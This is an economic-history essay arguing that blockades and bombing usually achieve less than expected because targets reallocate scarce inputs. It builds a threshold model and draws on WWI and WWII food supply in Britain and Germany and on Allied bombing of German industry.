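# Reallocation under blockade: why cutting off supplies usually achieves less than expected

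## How reallocation blunts a cut in supply

Input denial is an attempt to weaken an adversary by cutting off something it uses. Navies do it by blockade, air forces by bombing factories and railways, and governments at peace by sanctions and export controls. Economists and historians who have studied such attempts find that the activity under attack tends to go on much longer than the attacker expected, in large part because of reallocation. The target gives up its least important uses of the scarce input and keeps the important ones supplied. The attacker's reasoning is usually simpler, for example that an army cannot move without fuel, so taking away the fuel will stop it. Economists developed the argument about reallocation by studying wars between states, but it is relevant to anything that depends on a supply someone else can interrupt, including artificial intelligence, which depends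 on computing power.

In 1899 the Polish financier Ivan Bloch forecast that a great war between industrial powers would end in famine. He compared each country's home harvest of wheat, barley and rye with its normal consumption and counted the days of the year that the harvest would not cover. On the figures for 1894–95, Austria was 7 days short, France 36, Germany 102 and England 274, which left England with about three months of bread. Russia exported grain and had no shortfall. In 1910 the journalist Norman Angell made a related argument that factories without imported materials or export markets would close and their workers would sink into poverty. Angell's book sold two million copies, and the economic historian Mark Harrison points out in *Economic Warfare* (2023) that some readers drew a conclusion Angell had not intended, that if trade was so fragile, a naval blockade could win a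 war.

The war came in 1914 and lasted four years. By Harrison's account, the output that each side could put into fighting grew until 1917 or 1918, and civilian living standards sank slowly. They sank fastest in the more agrarian economies of the continent, which Bloch had thought safest, while Britain avoided famine. According to *Do Economic Warfare and Sanctions Work?* (Broadberry and Harrison, 2025), Britain and France responded too cautiously to Italian and Japanese aggression in the 1930s, partly because they still thought economies were so fragile that even limited sanctions would ruin economic life.

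The explanation that economists now give goes back to Mancur Olson, who in 1962 and 1963 published studies of the bombing of Germany and of Britain's food supply in three wars. Harrison set out its logic in a 2019 column for VoxEU. Olson argued that, for any good, it is the "type of use that distinguishes a necessity from a luxury". Grain keeps people alive, but it is also used to fatten cattle and brew beer, and people in a rich country eat a good deal more than they need. Olson was answering Bloch, who had treated food as a necessity and inferred that a country short of it must starve.

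The effect of a cut in supply depends on the value of the marginal units, the last ones people buy. In a market economy, people keep buying a good until another dollar's worth of it is worth no more to them than a dollar's worth of something else. The last dollar spent on food therefore brings about as much benefit as the last dollar spent on shoes, even though people need food to live and most could get by in old shoes. If the target can choose what to give up, an attacker who removes a tenth of the food supply removes the least valuable tenth. People lose the food that keeps them from starving, which is enormously valuable, only after everything less valuable has gone.

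Olson disagreed with planners who reasoned from fixed ratios. Wassily Leontief's input-output tables, for instance, record how much of each industry's product every other industry uses, and a planner who treats those proportions as unchangeable will conclude that losing any one "essential" commodity cripples every industry that depends on it. Allied analysts thought this about ball bearings, but German war production hardly changed when bombers wrecked about half of the country's capacity to make them. Olson still thought such attacks could be worthwhile. He thought they fail mainly when the target is wealthy, so that every commodity has many inessential uses, and when the attacker interrupts only part of the supply.

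### Other ways to absorb a cut

Broadberry and Harrison find that targets rarely submitted or suffered the damage, though attackers have often assumed that these were the only two options. Their eight case studies run from the Anglo-French wars after 1688 to the sanctions on apartheid South Africa. Some targets fought off the attacking ships and planes, and some conquered a new source of supply. Japan widened its war when it faced American oil sanctions in 1941.

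The target of a blockade has at least four distinct economic responses. Reallocation moves what remains of a scarce input from low-priority to critical uses. Substitution meets the same need with a different input or method, as when German producers in the First World War replaced raw cotton with flax, hemp and wood fibre. The target can also draw down its stocks or find new suppliers. In the American Civil War, the Confederate states withheld their cotton, hoping to force Britain to act, but Britain could buy cotton elsewhere.

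Reallocation can begin on the day the supply stops, because it requires only a decision about who goes without, not a new factory, warehouse or ally. The other responses change how much reallocation has to achieve. A new supplier makes the cut smaller, a substitute reduces the critical need, and a stock delays the shortage. Historians often call all of these responses "substitution", which makes it hard to tell which of them saved the target.

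### The threshold

A small model shows when reallocation is enough. Suppose a target economy uses one unit of some input each month. Critical uses, which the target protects first, require a share c, called the critical share. Low-priority uses take the remaining 1 − c. An attacker then removes a share d, net of any replacements the target can buy elsewhere, so 1 − d still arrives each month.

If every user takes the same percentage cut, critical uses lose the fraction d of their supply, which falls from c to c(1 − d). Halving the fuel supply, for example, would halve the number of tanks that can be fuelled.

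If instead the target reallocates fully, critical uses draw first on whatever arrives. They need c, and they lose nothing as long as 1 − d is at least as large as c. The condition for no critical loss is therefore

d ≤ 1 − c.

Past that threshold low-priority uses get nothing at all, and critical uses fall short by the fraction 1 − (1 − d)/c.

Substitutes raise the threshold. If they can meet a fraction s of the critical need, critical uses require only c(1 − s) of the scarce input, and the target can lose up to 1 − c(1 − s) of its supply before anything critical suffers. Stocks leave the threshold where it is but postpone the loss. Beyond the threshold the monthly gap is c(1 − s) − (1 − d), so a stock K, measured in months of former supply, lasts

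K / [c(1 − s) − (1 − d)] months.

Two invented cases show how much the outcome depends on c. In both, the attacker removes half the supply (d = 0.5) and no substitutes exist (s = 0).

Suppose a blockade halves the supply of a good, and critical uses need 40% of the former supply. If critical uses are supplied first, they still get everything they need. Low-priority uses bear the whole loss, and the amount they receive falls from 60% of the former supply to 10%, a drop of 83%.

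If a blockade halves supply and critical uses need 90% of the former amount, they will run 44% short once stocks are gone, even if they get everything that still arrives. Equal cuts for all uses would leave them 50% short, so reallocation reduces their shortage only slightly. The monthly gap is 40% of former supply, so a stock equal to two months of former supply would fill it for five months. Closing the gap permanently would require substitutes that meet 44% of the critical need.

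The table gives the loss to critical uses for cuts of other sizes, again without stocks or substitutes.

| Share of supply removed | Loss with equal cuts | Loss with full reallocation, c = 0.4 | Loss with full reallocation, c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 0% | 22% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 44% |
| 70% | 70% | 25% | 67% |
| 90% | 90% | 75% | 89% |

The column for c = 0.4 shows why attackers so often misjudge their progress. Critical uses are unaffected until the attacker has removed 60% of the supply, and each further percentage point removed reduces them by 2.5 points. Somebody who watches only weapons output will see the same level at a cut of 20% as at 59%, and may give up just before the attack would begin to work.

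The target's cushion consists of the low-priority uses, idle capacity and stocks that it can give up or draw down before critical uses suffer. Olson's two conditions fit the model because wealth makes c low and a partial interruption makes d low. Bloch was wrong both to ignore reallocation and to assume that imports would stop completely. England's home harvest covered about a quarter of its grain, so a complete stop would have meant d = 0.75, and reallocation alone could have protected the critical uses only if they took no more than a quarter of normal consumption. Britain in fact kept its access to Atlantic trade, and its farmers had room to plant more.

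Some countries prepare for blockade by cutting imports in advance, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1930s. They eliminated imports that were inessential or easy to produce at home, and the resulting fall in trade seemed to make them safer. But Broadberry and Harrison observe that their remaining imports were increasingly goods they could not produce themselves at any price. All three lacked oil, and Germany was also short of good iron ore, Italy of coal and Japan of iron. In the model's terms, the critical share of their remaining imports had risen before any blockade began, so losing one more unit did more harm, although they had fewer units to lose.

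### The elasticity of substitution

The threshold model has a sharp edge because it sorts all uses into two kinds. Economists more often work with a smooth formula and a single number, the elasticity of substitution, which they write σ. It measures how easily one input replaces another: the percentage by which users change the ratio of two inputs when the relative price of those inputs changes by one percent. Zero means that they cannot change it at all. In the formula with a constant elasticity, output is

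Y = [a·E^ρ + (1 − a)·X^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

E is the input being cut off, and X is all other inputs. E, X and output Y all equal 1 before the cut, and a is E's share of total cost. When σ = 0, the inputs are used in fixed ratios, and output equals the smaller of E and X. When σ = 1, output equals E^a·X^(1−a).

Suppose the supply of an input that makes up a hypothetical 5% of costs is halved while other inputs stay the same. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0, output falls by 50%. At σ = 0.1, which is still very rigid, it falls by about 31%. The loss is 13% at 0.2, 5% at 0.5 and 3% at 1. Most of the protection comes from the first small increases in σ above zero, so a planner who rounds a low elasticity down to zero will greatly overestimate the loss.

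The elasticity also depends heavily on whether it is measured for one plant or for a whole economy. An engineer may correctly report that a plant cannot maintain its output with less gas. For example, two factories might each burn 50 units of gas, with no way to use less per unit of output. One makes goods worth 90 and the other makes goods worth 10. If the gas supply halves and both run at half speed, their joint output drops from 100 to 50. If the second factory closes and the first takes all the remaining gas, output drops only to 90. Each plant has an elasticity of zero, yet the pair behaves as though gas were fairly easy to replace, because the gas can move between them. A whole economy has thousands of such pairs. It can also import the closed factory's product, and its consumers can shift their spending toward goods that take less gas to make.

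Much of the argument over whether Germany could do without Russian gas in 2022 depended on this point. In *What if?*, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2024) expected manageable losses, partly because of "reallocation along the production chain". Looking back in *The Power of Substitution*, Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023) concluded that elasticities are indeed larger for the whole economy than for its parts. Hassan (2023) agreed in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, but allowed that the same shock may have been a major one for the chemical company BASF. A firm's accurate forecast of its own ruin can therefore be a poor guide to the effect on the country.

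### What reallocation requires

All of this assumes that someone can rank the uses and enforce the ranking. In a market, prices can do both. Marginal Revolution's *Substitutes Are Everywhere* (2023) describes a price as "a signal wrapped up in an incentive". When the price rises, the users who value the input least stop buying it, and nobody has to identify them. Hassan's main reservation about the German forecasts was that models of a whole economy assume these signals and incentives survive, and he noted that bad policy has often destroyed them. If a government caps the price or pays every user's higher bill, it removes the incentive to use less. The allocation then moves back toward equal cuts or first come, first served.

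Prices also rank uses by what people can pay, which may have little to do with what a government at war wants. A government that puts shells ahead of restaurants has to outbid the restaurants or ration them. Britain protected its shipping space in both world wars through strict rationing and controls. Administrators can make many mistakes in ranking uses if the remaining supply is well above what critical uses need. In the invented case with c = 0.4, critical uses need four-fifths of what still arrives, so the authorities can lose a fifth of it to hoarding and the black market without harming those uses. With c = 0.9, any such loss would reduce the supply for critical uses.

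The input must also be able to move from the users who give it up to the users who need it. Coal in one region can't supply a steelworks in another if no trains run between them, and a part made to fit one machine may be useless in another. Harrison explains the unusual effect of attacks on transport by noting that a modern economy has many ways to turn materials into products, but all of them depend on carrying things from place to place.

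The model's final assumption is that giving up low-priority uses now does not harm critical uses later. This is its weakest assumption, because the people who lose food, heating and clothing are very often the people who make the weapons.

### The displacement effect and its limit

In all eight of their cases, Broadberry and Harrison find what they call a displacement effect, in which a regime under economic attack shifts the burden onto ordinary people. The choice of target makes little difference, because even when sanctions single out the regime's own income or its imports of war materials to spare everyone else, the government can use its budget and police powers to compensate the people who serve it, and their enterprises, at the expense of those outside the ruling circle.

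Southern Africa gives an example from peacetime. The white governments of Rhodesia and South Africa kept minority rule going for years under international sanctions. Much of the cost fell on African workers, whom the sanctions were meant to help, and this shielded the governments. Some members of the white elite even profited, because foreign firms that had to leave sold their assets cheaply.

Displacement makes a cut in supply look harmless when it is only slow to take effect. Broadberry and Harrison show why by extending Olson's reasoning over two periods. In the first period, the economy covers the lost supply by economising, finding substitutes, drawing down inventories and cutting inessential uses, so the uses that the regime cares about suffer little or no harm. But the economy then enters the second period with smaller reserves, fewer easy savings and a higher marginal cost for every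 good. If the attack continues, the regime must repeat these measures from a worse position. Households must work harder on less, and the process can last only while they are willing and able to do so.

The threshold model can account for uses becoming critical over time if c, the critical share, is allowed to rise. Clothing for munitions workers is a low-priority use in the first winter, when they own coats, but a critical one in the third, when the coats have worn out. In the invented case where the attacker removes half the supply, the loss reaches the uses the regime has been protecting once the critical share rises from 0.4 to just above 0.5, even if the attacker doesn't tighten the blockade.

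Displacement therefore ends where civilians have nothing left to give up. This limit is partly physical, set by hunger, sickness and exhaustion, and partly moral and political, because people become unwilling to make sacrifices and their leaders grow afraid to ask for more. Nobody knows the limit in advance, so a regime that relies on displacement is betting that it will reach its goal first. Japan lost that bet, even though it turned shipyards over to replacing the merchant ships American submarines sank, found quicker ways to produce, and cut consumption severely. These measures only delayed its economic collapse. Broadberry and Harrison use Hemingway's description of how a man goes bankrupt, "Gradually, then suddenly," to describe this kind of collapse.

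There is much better evidence that shortages are shifted onto civilians than there is about how much civilians can bear before resistance collapses. Broadberry and Harrison count five such collapses: France in 1814–15, the Confederacy in 1865, Germany in 1918 and again in 1945, and Japan in 1945. Each time, the country was also losing on the battlefield, and its armies were taking men and materials from the same civilians the blockade was depriving. We therefore can't tell from these cases how long those civilians would have held out against a blockade alone.

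## Food in Britain and Germany under blockade

Between 1914 and 1918 Britain and Germany each tried to starve the other, and Britain fared better even though it grew less of its own food. Before the war British farms produced about 35% of the calories the country ate, and German farms about 80%. Nearly all of Britain's imported food came by sea, while Germany had neighbours who could supply it overland. Britain still fed its people adequately throughout the war. Kramer's *Naval Blockade (of Germany)* (2020) reports estimates of 478,500 to 800,000 German civilian deaths from diseases related to hunger and malnutrition.

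Trade policy explains the difference in farming. Britain had admitted foreign grain freely since the 1840s. Germany put tariffs on grain in 1879 and had raised them to around 40% by the last years before the war. Broadberry and Vonyó (2025), in *Blockading Britain and Germany during World War 1*, show that between 1885 and 1913 wheat production shrank by 28% in Britain and grew by 60% in Germany. Germany therefore seemed better prepared for a blockade. Olson, in *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963), attributed much of Britain's survival to substitution, by which he meant giving things up as well as replacing them.

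In December 1916 Henning von Holtzendorff, chief of the German naval staff, argued that submarines attacking without warning could sink 600,000 tons of shipping a month and frighten away at least two-fifths of neutral ships. He predicted that traffic to Britain would fall by 39% within five months, and that hunger and riots would force the government to sue for peace. The campaign began on 1 February 1917. Over its first four months submarines sank about 630,000 tons a month, and in April losses worldwide reached 881,000 tons. The sinkings slightly exceeded his forecast, but Britain did not sue for peace.

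### What Britain gave up

Britain's scarce input was shipping space. During the first two years of the war, rationing happened mostly through prices. As shipping grew scarcer, imported goods became more expensive and people bought less of them. David Lloyd George's government, which took office in December 1916, added direct controls. In February 1917 the War Cabinet approved a programme to cut imports by 500,000 tons a month. Total imports fell from 44.3 million tons in 1916 to 37.3 million in 1917, or by about 583,000 tons a month, which exceeded the target.

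Investment was among the easiest things to give up. Net investment in buildings and equipment averaged £77 million a year between 1900 and 1913, in 1900 prices. In 1916 it was minus £28 million, as buildings and machines wore out faster than the country replaced them. Much of the saving came from building fewer houses, factories and offices, which require timber, iron and steel, materials that take up a lot of shipping space. Britain could put off this construction for a few years, though it would have to make it up later.

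Britain also saved shipping space by cutting exports. Outgoing ships had room for them, but British factories made them from imported materials, so producing less for foreign customers freed space on incoming ships. Britain lost the foreign money those exports would have earned, but it could afford to because, as Kramer notes, it had "virtually inexhaustible credit" in North America.

The government also took control of food, and eventually bought and sold 85% of what people ate. A Wheat Commission restricted brewing and made millers extract more flour from each ton of grain, so people had less beer and coarser bread. Ministers subsidized bread to keep it cheap. They first asked people to limit what they ate, then approved sugar rationing in June 1917 and introduced formal national rationing in July 1918.

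British farmers shifted from livestock to crops. An acre of grain or potatoes provides more calories than the meat or milk from an acre of pasture, so a new Food Production Department pressed farmers to plough up grassland, and the Corn Production Act of 1917 guaranteed them minimum prices for grain. Farm output had changed greatly by 1918.

| British farm output (thousand tons) | 1913 | 1918 | Change |
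|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 1,541 | 2,428 | +58% |
| Oats | 1,986 | 2,965 | +49% |
| Potatoes | 3,865 | 5,360 | +39% |
| Beef and veal | 753 | 557 | −26% |
| Pork | 224 | 65 | −71% |
| Fresh milk and cream | 4,510 | 3,325 | −26% |

Part of this harvest drew on fertility that had built up in the grassland over years without crops. Free trade had unintentionally created this reserve, because cheap American grain had pushed British farmers out of cereals and into livestock. German farmers, protected by tariffs, had kept planting cereals and had less spare land to plough up.

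These adjustments kept calorie consumption close to its pre-war level. The figures that Broadberry and Vonyó use convert the population into an equivalent number of adult men doing average work, each of whom needs 3,300 calories a day. Consumption per "man" was 3,442 calories before the war, 3,320 in 1917, the worst year, and 3,358 in 1918. The 1917 figure was only 20 calories above the requirement, but it was less than 4% below the pre-war level. The diet changed much more. By 1918 people were getting 45% fewer calories from butchers' meat, 46% fewer from butter and 36% fewer from sugar, and they were eating more flour, potatoes and margarine.

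Giving food priority on ships and limiting what people ate seem to have mattered more than the ploughing campaign, at least before the war ended. *World War I*, a set of lecture slides (Harrison 2019), gives a national balance of calories supplied and needed. Home farms supplied about as many calories in 1918 as before the war, and 9% more than in 1916, a bad year. People probably ate much of the large 1918 harvest in 1919. Food controls reduced the country's needs in 1918 by about 14%, saving four times as many calories as home farms had added since 1916. The calories in imported food fell by only 6% between 1916 and 1917, while the weight of all imports fell by 16%, because most of the cut fell on other cargoes.

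The same balance shows that 1916 was the only year with a serious food shortage, when supply was about 7% below demand. That December, German leaders believed that Britain had six weeks of food left. In their forecast, they treated Britain's worst moment as its normal condition and assumed that the country would keep using its ships as before.

### Convoys and new ships

Reallocation could not have kept Britain fed if sinkings had continued at the rate of April 1917. Harrison estimates that submarines had about 20 million tons of shipping to target in 1914. At April's rate, they would have sunk half of that in less than a year if no ships had been replaced. Convoys reduced the losses, though the Admiralty was sceptical and tried them only after Lloyd George pressed for them. In the open Atlantic, a submarine was no more likely to find a convoy than to find a single ship, and the convoy had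 warships to defend it. Between May 1917 and November 1918, 16,693 ships sailed in convoys, where submarines torpedoed 102 of them. By September 1917, worldwide losses had fallen below 300,000 tons a month, and they stayed near that level.

From May 1918 the Allies and neutral countries built more shipping each month than they lost. The British fleet still shrank by 680,000 tons of carrying capacity between January and October 1918, but the American fleet grew by 2.2 million tons. A country without such an ally would have had to give up much more.

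Britain also got more use out of the ships it had. It moved its purchases from distant suppliers such as Australia to the United States and Canada, so that each ship could make more voyages a year. North America's share of British imports rose from 25% in 1914 to 49% in 1918. Battalions of transport workers sped up unloading, and the number of their men working in the ports each day rose from 2,131 to 5,760 between January and July 1917. In the threshold model, these measures, together with the convoys and shipyards, kept down d, the share of supply that Britain lost. Britain dealt with the remaining loss by giving things up, and probably neither approach would have been enough alone.

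### How Germany lost its own harvest

The Allied blockade of Germany tightened slowly. At first Germany bought through neutral neighbours, and in early 1916 the Netherlands alone was sending it 5 million marks' worth of food a day. The Allies pressed the neutrals to limit this trade, and the United States joined in enforcing the blockade after it entered the war in April 1917. Germans were hungry by then. The official ration was down to 1,344 calories a day in autumn 1916 and 1,100 by summer 1917, and people had to use the black market to survive. In 1917, the last full year before the influenza pandemic, the death rate among German women was 23% higher than in 1913, while in England and Wales it was lower than before the war.

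Broadberry and Vonyó ask how much of this hunger came from lost imports. The historian Gerd Hardach had conjectured that the demands of the war did more damage to the German economy than the blockade. To test this for food, they multiply each source's share of prewar calories by the proportion of that source that Germany lost.

| Source of food | Share before the war | Fall, 1913–18 | Loss as a percentage of pre-war consumption | Share of the total loss |
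|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home production | 80% | 40% | 32.0 | 72.4% |
| Imports | 20% | 61% | 12.2 | 27.6% |
| Total | 100% | | 44.2 | 100% |

The 61% fall covers all German imports, so food imports may have fallen by a larger or smaller percentage. In their conclusion, Broadberry and Vonyó put the blockade's share at 17.5% to 27.6%.

Lost imports accounted for only about a quarter of the fall in Germany's bread grain supply between 1913 and 1917, on a rough calculation from Kramer's figures. In 1913 Germany imported about 240,000 tons of wheat and rye a month and harvested the equivalent of about 1.4 million tons a month. By 1917 monthly imports had fallen to little more than 3,000 tons and monthly home output to 703,000 tons.

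German food production fell largely because the army took what farms needed. Two-thirds of the men in agriculture joined up, and the women, children, old men and prisoners of war who took over could not make up for them. The army also requisitioned the horses that pulled the ploughs. In 1916 the Hindenburg Programme, a plan to sharply increase munitions production, required still more men. It overloaded the railways, and that winter the whole economy ran short of coal.

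Nitrates supply crops with nitrogen and are also a raw material for explosives. Germany had imported its sodium nitrate from Chile. When those shipments stopped, the chemical company BASF expanded Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch's new process for making ammonia from nitrogen in the air. Its annual output grew from the equivalent of 6,000 tons of nitrogen to 200,000. With the help of another new process, German industry was making 90% of the nitrogen needed for explosives and 70% of what farms needed by the end of 1915. The substitution was very successful, but explosives came first, and yields per hectare fell. In 1944, German planners again had to choose between using nitrogen for explosives and using it for crops.

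Farmers also had little reason to sell what they grew, because factories had turned to war work and made few things farmers might want to buy. When the government capped the price of one food, farmers switched to one without a cap, and officials responded with more controls. By 1916 there was a War Corporation for Sauerkraut. After a heavy snowfall, Berliners joked that the best way to clear the streets was to found an Imperial Snow Corporation. In the winter of 1916–17, while people in the cities lived on turnips, farmers in some regions with surplus potatoes hoarded them or fed them to their animals.

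Germany's pig slaughter of 1915 was an attempt at the kind of reallocation that later worked in Britain. A commission of experts and officials advised in December 1914 that pigs were competing with people for grain, and by the middle of April farmers had killed 9 million of them. But the slaughter reduced the food supply in the long run, because pigs also produced manure, which the fields needed more than ever now that nitrates were going into shells. Britain cut its pork output by 71% without comparable harm, probably because its newly ploughed fields were still fertile and it could import bacon. British consumption of bacon and ham was 38% higher in 1918 than before the war.

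German planners had ranked farming below the army and the munitions industry. For a while the ranking seemed to work, because losing labour and fertiliser reduces a harvest only months later, and combat troops never went seriously short of food. But munitions workers also needed food, so some of the men, horses and nitrates that the planners took from farms had been meeting a critical need. The critical share was therefore higher than the planners thought. A blockaded country can do itself a great deal of damage in this way, whether or not the attacker tightens the blockade.

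### The case for blaming the blockade

Many people at the time, and many historians since, have held the blockade responsible for Germany's defeat. *Food in Wartime* (Smith, 1940) quotes Lloyd George's judgement that the food question "ultimately decided the issue" and attributes the collapse of Germany and Austria to civilian hunger. An essay in the Dublin Review of Books describes the blockade as an attempt to break German morale through hardship and concludes that it succeeded "after a slow start". *The British Blockade During World War I* quotes the historian Eric Osborne, who considers economic pressure from the sea Britain's greatest contribution to the Allied cause.

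One could defend this view by arguing that Germany depended more on imports than Broadberry and Vonyó assume. Some historians estimate that Germany imported a third or more of its food, although Kramer sees no good reason to doubt the usual figure of about 20%. The next table repeats the calculation with other assumptions but keeps the 40% fall in home production.

| Imported share of food before the war | Imports' share of the loss if they fell by 61% | Imports' share of the loss if they stopped completely |
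|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 38% |
| 25% | 34% | 45% |
| 33% | 43% | 56% |

Lost imports explain most of the hunger only if Germany had imported a third of its food and then received none at all.

A better objection is that the blockade also damaged German farming. The calculation attributes the whole fall in home production to mobilisation. But Germany had been importing nitrates and about 6 million tons of animal fodder a year, so some of the lost meat and grain production should be attributed to the blockade. To explain half of the lost consumption, the blockade would have to have caused about 31% of the fall in home production in addition to the lost imports, which is not impossible. Kramer judges that the blockade and the rest of Allied economic warfare contributed "at most half" of the external effect on Germany's food supply, and that internal causes probably did more.

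Fats are the strongest evidence for the older view. Germany imported 42% of its fats, by one wartime estimate, and nearly all of its vegetable oils. Before the war it consumed about 750,000 tons more fats and oils a year than it produced, and in 1917 it imported only 5,181 tons. If home production of fats fell by 40%, like farm output in general, lost imports would account for 64% of the shortage. The true share may be lower, because the loss of so many pigs must have cut home production sharply. Even so, the fat shortage was largely due to lost imports, and an average over all calories hides this.

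Germany would have lost some of those imports even without the Allied naval blockade. Russia had supplied a fifth of its imported wheat in 1913 and almost half of its imported bran, and that trade ended when the two countries went to war. Germany was also losing the means to pay for imports, because more than half of its prewar exports had gone to countries that were fighting it by 1917. An enemy's refusal to sell is still a form of input denial, but it is not an effect of the naval blockade.

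The timing also counts against the claim that hunger decided the war. In 1918, when the blockade was nearly complete, Germans had less fat and protein than during the turnip winter but more calories. Kramer argues that the Allies won on the battlefield and that civilian morale played no part in the German high command's decision to stop fighting. He thinks shortages of oil and industrial materials did more than hunger to shift the military balance. Kramer goes further than Broadberry and Harrison, who count Germany in 1918 among their cases of collapsing civilian resistance.

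The blockade got the blame partly because anyone could understand that an enemy navy was stopping food ships, while the connection between conscription and a poor harvest two years later was much harder to see. The Allies also kept the blockade in place for eight months after the armistice. The belief that the blockade had caused the hunger influenced Hitler, who later said he needed Ukraine so that nobody could starve Germany again "like in the last war".

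### Britain in the Second World War

Britain abandoned the farming policy that had served it in 1917 and 1918. Grain prices collapsed after the war, and in August 1921, to save money, Parliament repealed the guarantees to farmers. By 1939 the country was again importing about two-thirds of its calories. Imports of dry cargo (everything not carried by tanker) then fell from 41.9 million tons in 1940 to 22.9 million in 1942 and recovered only to 26.4 million in 1943, according to Weir's *German Submarine Blockade, Overseas Imports, and British Military Production*. Food imports fell by 45% between 1940 and 1942.

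The government responded with the policy of 1917 on a larger scale. British farmers increased tilled land from 8.3 million acres in 1939 to 13.7 million in 1944. The number of pigs fell from 3.8 million to 1.6 million by 1943, and poultry from 64 million to 35 million. But farmers kept their cattle, because dairy cows turn feed into calories and protein more efficiently than animals raised for meat. By 1943–44 farms were producing 55% more calories than before the war, and 91% more after subtracting the calories that depended on imported feed and seed.

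*War of attrition* (Harrison and Voth, 2025) reports that average consumption in Britain stayed at 2,800 to 2,900 calories a person a day, compared with 3,000 before the war. The government never had to ration bread or potatoes during the war. Olson estimated that growing more food at home and eating more bread and potatoes saved 50 million tons of shipping, or nearly two years of peacetime imports other than oil. Harrison and Voth add that some countries that had been nearly self-sufficient in food fared worse, because they were poorer and had fewer inessential uses to give up, or because their economies were too poorly connected to make efficient substitutions.

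British industry managed with fewer imports partly because Britain shipped in more finished metal and less ore. In 1939 it imported more than four tons of bauxite and aluminium for every ton of aluminium that reached its factories. By 1942 it imported mostly finished metal, and the ratio was about one to one. The supply of new aluminium more than doubled between those years, while the tonnage of these imports halved. Britain also bought more finished steel and less iron ore, stopped most of its steel exports, and collected about 4 million tons of scrap. Its factories had more steel in 1943 than in 1939. This was mainly substitution, and it relied on mills and smelters abroad, especially in North America, to do work Britain had previously done itself.

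Britain had to give up more for lack of timber than for lack of any other material. Imports fell from 9.5 million tons a year before the war to 1.75 million in 1943, and extra felling at home made up less than half of the difference. Officials checked every licence to use wood. They cut the many sizes of fish box to three or four, and people had to accept less furniture, lower heels on women's shoes and thinner coffins. The armed forces and the mines still got nearly all the timber they needed.

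Weir argues that British civilians can't have absorbed the whole loss of imports, and that the loss must also have reduced military production. Civilians could have absorbed it all only if they had a surplus beyond what kept them alive, willing and able to work, and the government was leaving that surplus alone. Britain had mobilised so thoroughly that there was no such surplus. If imports had been higher, some of the additional output would have gone to the war.

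Weir also argues that the reduction in military output was small, no more than a few percentage points, although Weir can't measure it exactly. The main limit on British output was factory capacity in 1940 and 1941 and manpower from the end of 1942. Shipping was the tightest constraint only at particular moments. The additional farming, logging and other work that replaced imports took about 1% of the civilian labour force. The threshold model would put the loss at zero, because it assumes that low-priority uses can absorb a cut without harming critical ones. That is a good approximation for a country with plenty of slack, but in a fully mobilised economy the labour that replaces lost imports has to come from other important work.

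The submarine campaign also harmed the Allies in ways that Weir's estimate does not include. Allied shipyards, many of them in the United States and Canada, built replacement merchant ships with steel and labour that could have gone into warships, and the escorts and aircraft that protected convoys could not fight elsewhere. But congested ports and a shortage of available cargoes may also have reduced imports, in which case submarines caused only part of an already small loss.

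## German war industry under bombing, 1942 to mid-1944

Bombers could attack supplies that no navy could reach by destroying factories inside the enemy's country. From 1942 to 1944, the monthly tonnage of bombs that Britain and the United States dropped on Germany grew roughly a hundredfold. Harrison notes that German war production tripled over the same years. Many people concluded that the bombing had failed, and economists have argued ever since about why.

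The Royal Air Force (RAF) had found that it lost too many aircraft by day and that its crews could find nothing smaller than a town by night. From February 1942 its policy was to bomb industrial towns, on the theory that workers without houses, water or trams would produce less. The Americans, who began operations that August, attacked particular factories in daylight. Only about 20% of the bombs aimed at precision targets landed within 1,000 feet of the aiming point, so some of the disappointment came from bombs that missed and left supplies intact, rather than from German adaptation.

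### How the planners chose targets

*The USSBS’ Eye on Europe* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2011) reports that before the war, instructors at the American Air Corps Tactical School taught that an economy resembled a spider's web, in which a disturbance in one part would shake all the others. Leontief's input-output tables offered a way to trace these connections, and he spent the war at the Office of Strategic Services, the American intelligence agency. According to Harrison and Voth, planners therefore looked for the intermediate goods that the widest range of weapons required, expecting a shortage of one of them to spread from factory to factory until war production collapsed. Ball bearings, which reduce friction in the moving parts of vehicles, aircraft and machine tools, seemed an ideal target.

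A simple equation shows where the expected collapse comes from. Let x₁ be the output of weapons and x₂ the output of everything else, and let a₁ and a₂ be the number of bearings that go into one unit of each. The economy then needs

B = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂

bearings. The input-output table supplies a₁ and a₂. If a planner holds both fixed, and also assumes that weapons and other goods keep their old proportions, halving B must halve the output of weapons. The same calculation gives the same answer for any other input, however minor, which might have been a warning.

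In the threshold model, by contrast, weapons factories that normally take 40 of every 100 bearings still get all 40 when bombing cuts the supply to 50. Output of other goods shrinks, while each weapon contains as many bearings as before. If engineers can also redesign the weapons to use half as many, the factories need only 20. According to the VoxEU column, Olson objected to fixed ratios in consumption as well as production, and a country at war can change what it consumes by decree.

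Some Allied planners understood that Germany's economy could adapt to bombing. In September 1942 a group of American economists and other scholars in London formed the Economic Objectives Unit, which advised the US air forces on targets. They visited British factories to learn which buildings mattered most in each process, and cleaned German ball bearings to record the markings. The economist W. W. Rostow, a member of the unit, recalls in *The Beginnings of Air Targeting* that by January 1943 it had agreed that target selection must allow for the ways a "mature and resourceful economy" could divert damage away from its armed forces. The word "cushion" was part of the unit's working vocabulary.

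The unit also estimated how long an army could fight on with the weapons it already had. Germany had about 2,000 fighters and was losing 650 a month, enough to turn over the whole force in about three months. It had 10,000 tanks and was losing 1,000 a month, which meant a turnover of ten months. The planners added several months for bearings in stock and weapons already on the assembly line. They concluded, on assumptions they considered optimistic, that a complete stop in bearing production would take five months to halve the fighter force and nine months to halve the tank force.

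The planners still recommended bearings, as the practical way to affect the whole of German war production with the least effort. Rostow's colleagues expected Germany to protect its fighter factories from the shortage, but they doubted that many people in the air forces understood this. Airmen spoke of "SEF and ball bearings" (SEF meant single-engine fighters) as though they were a single target. The planners had therefore allowed for reallocation in principle, but they lacked a good estimate of how many bearings German industry could do without.

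### What the Strategic Bombing Survey found

The Secretary of War established the United States Strategic Bombing Survey in November 1944 to find out what the bombing had achieved. Muir Fairchild, a general who had taught the web theory before the war, had proposed it. The air force chief, Henry Arnold, wanted a chairman with no stake in the answer and chose Franklin D'Olier, the president of the Prudential Insurance Company. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith directed the study of the bombing's overall economic effects.

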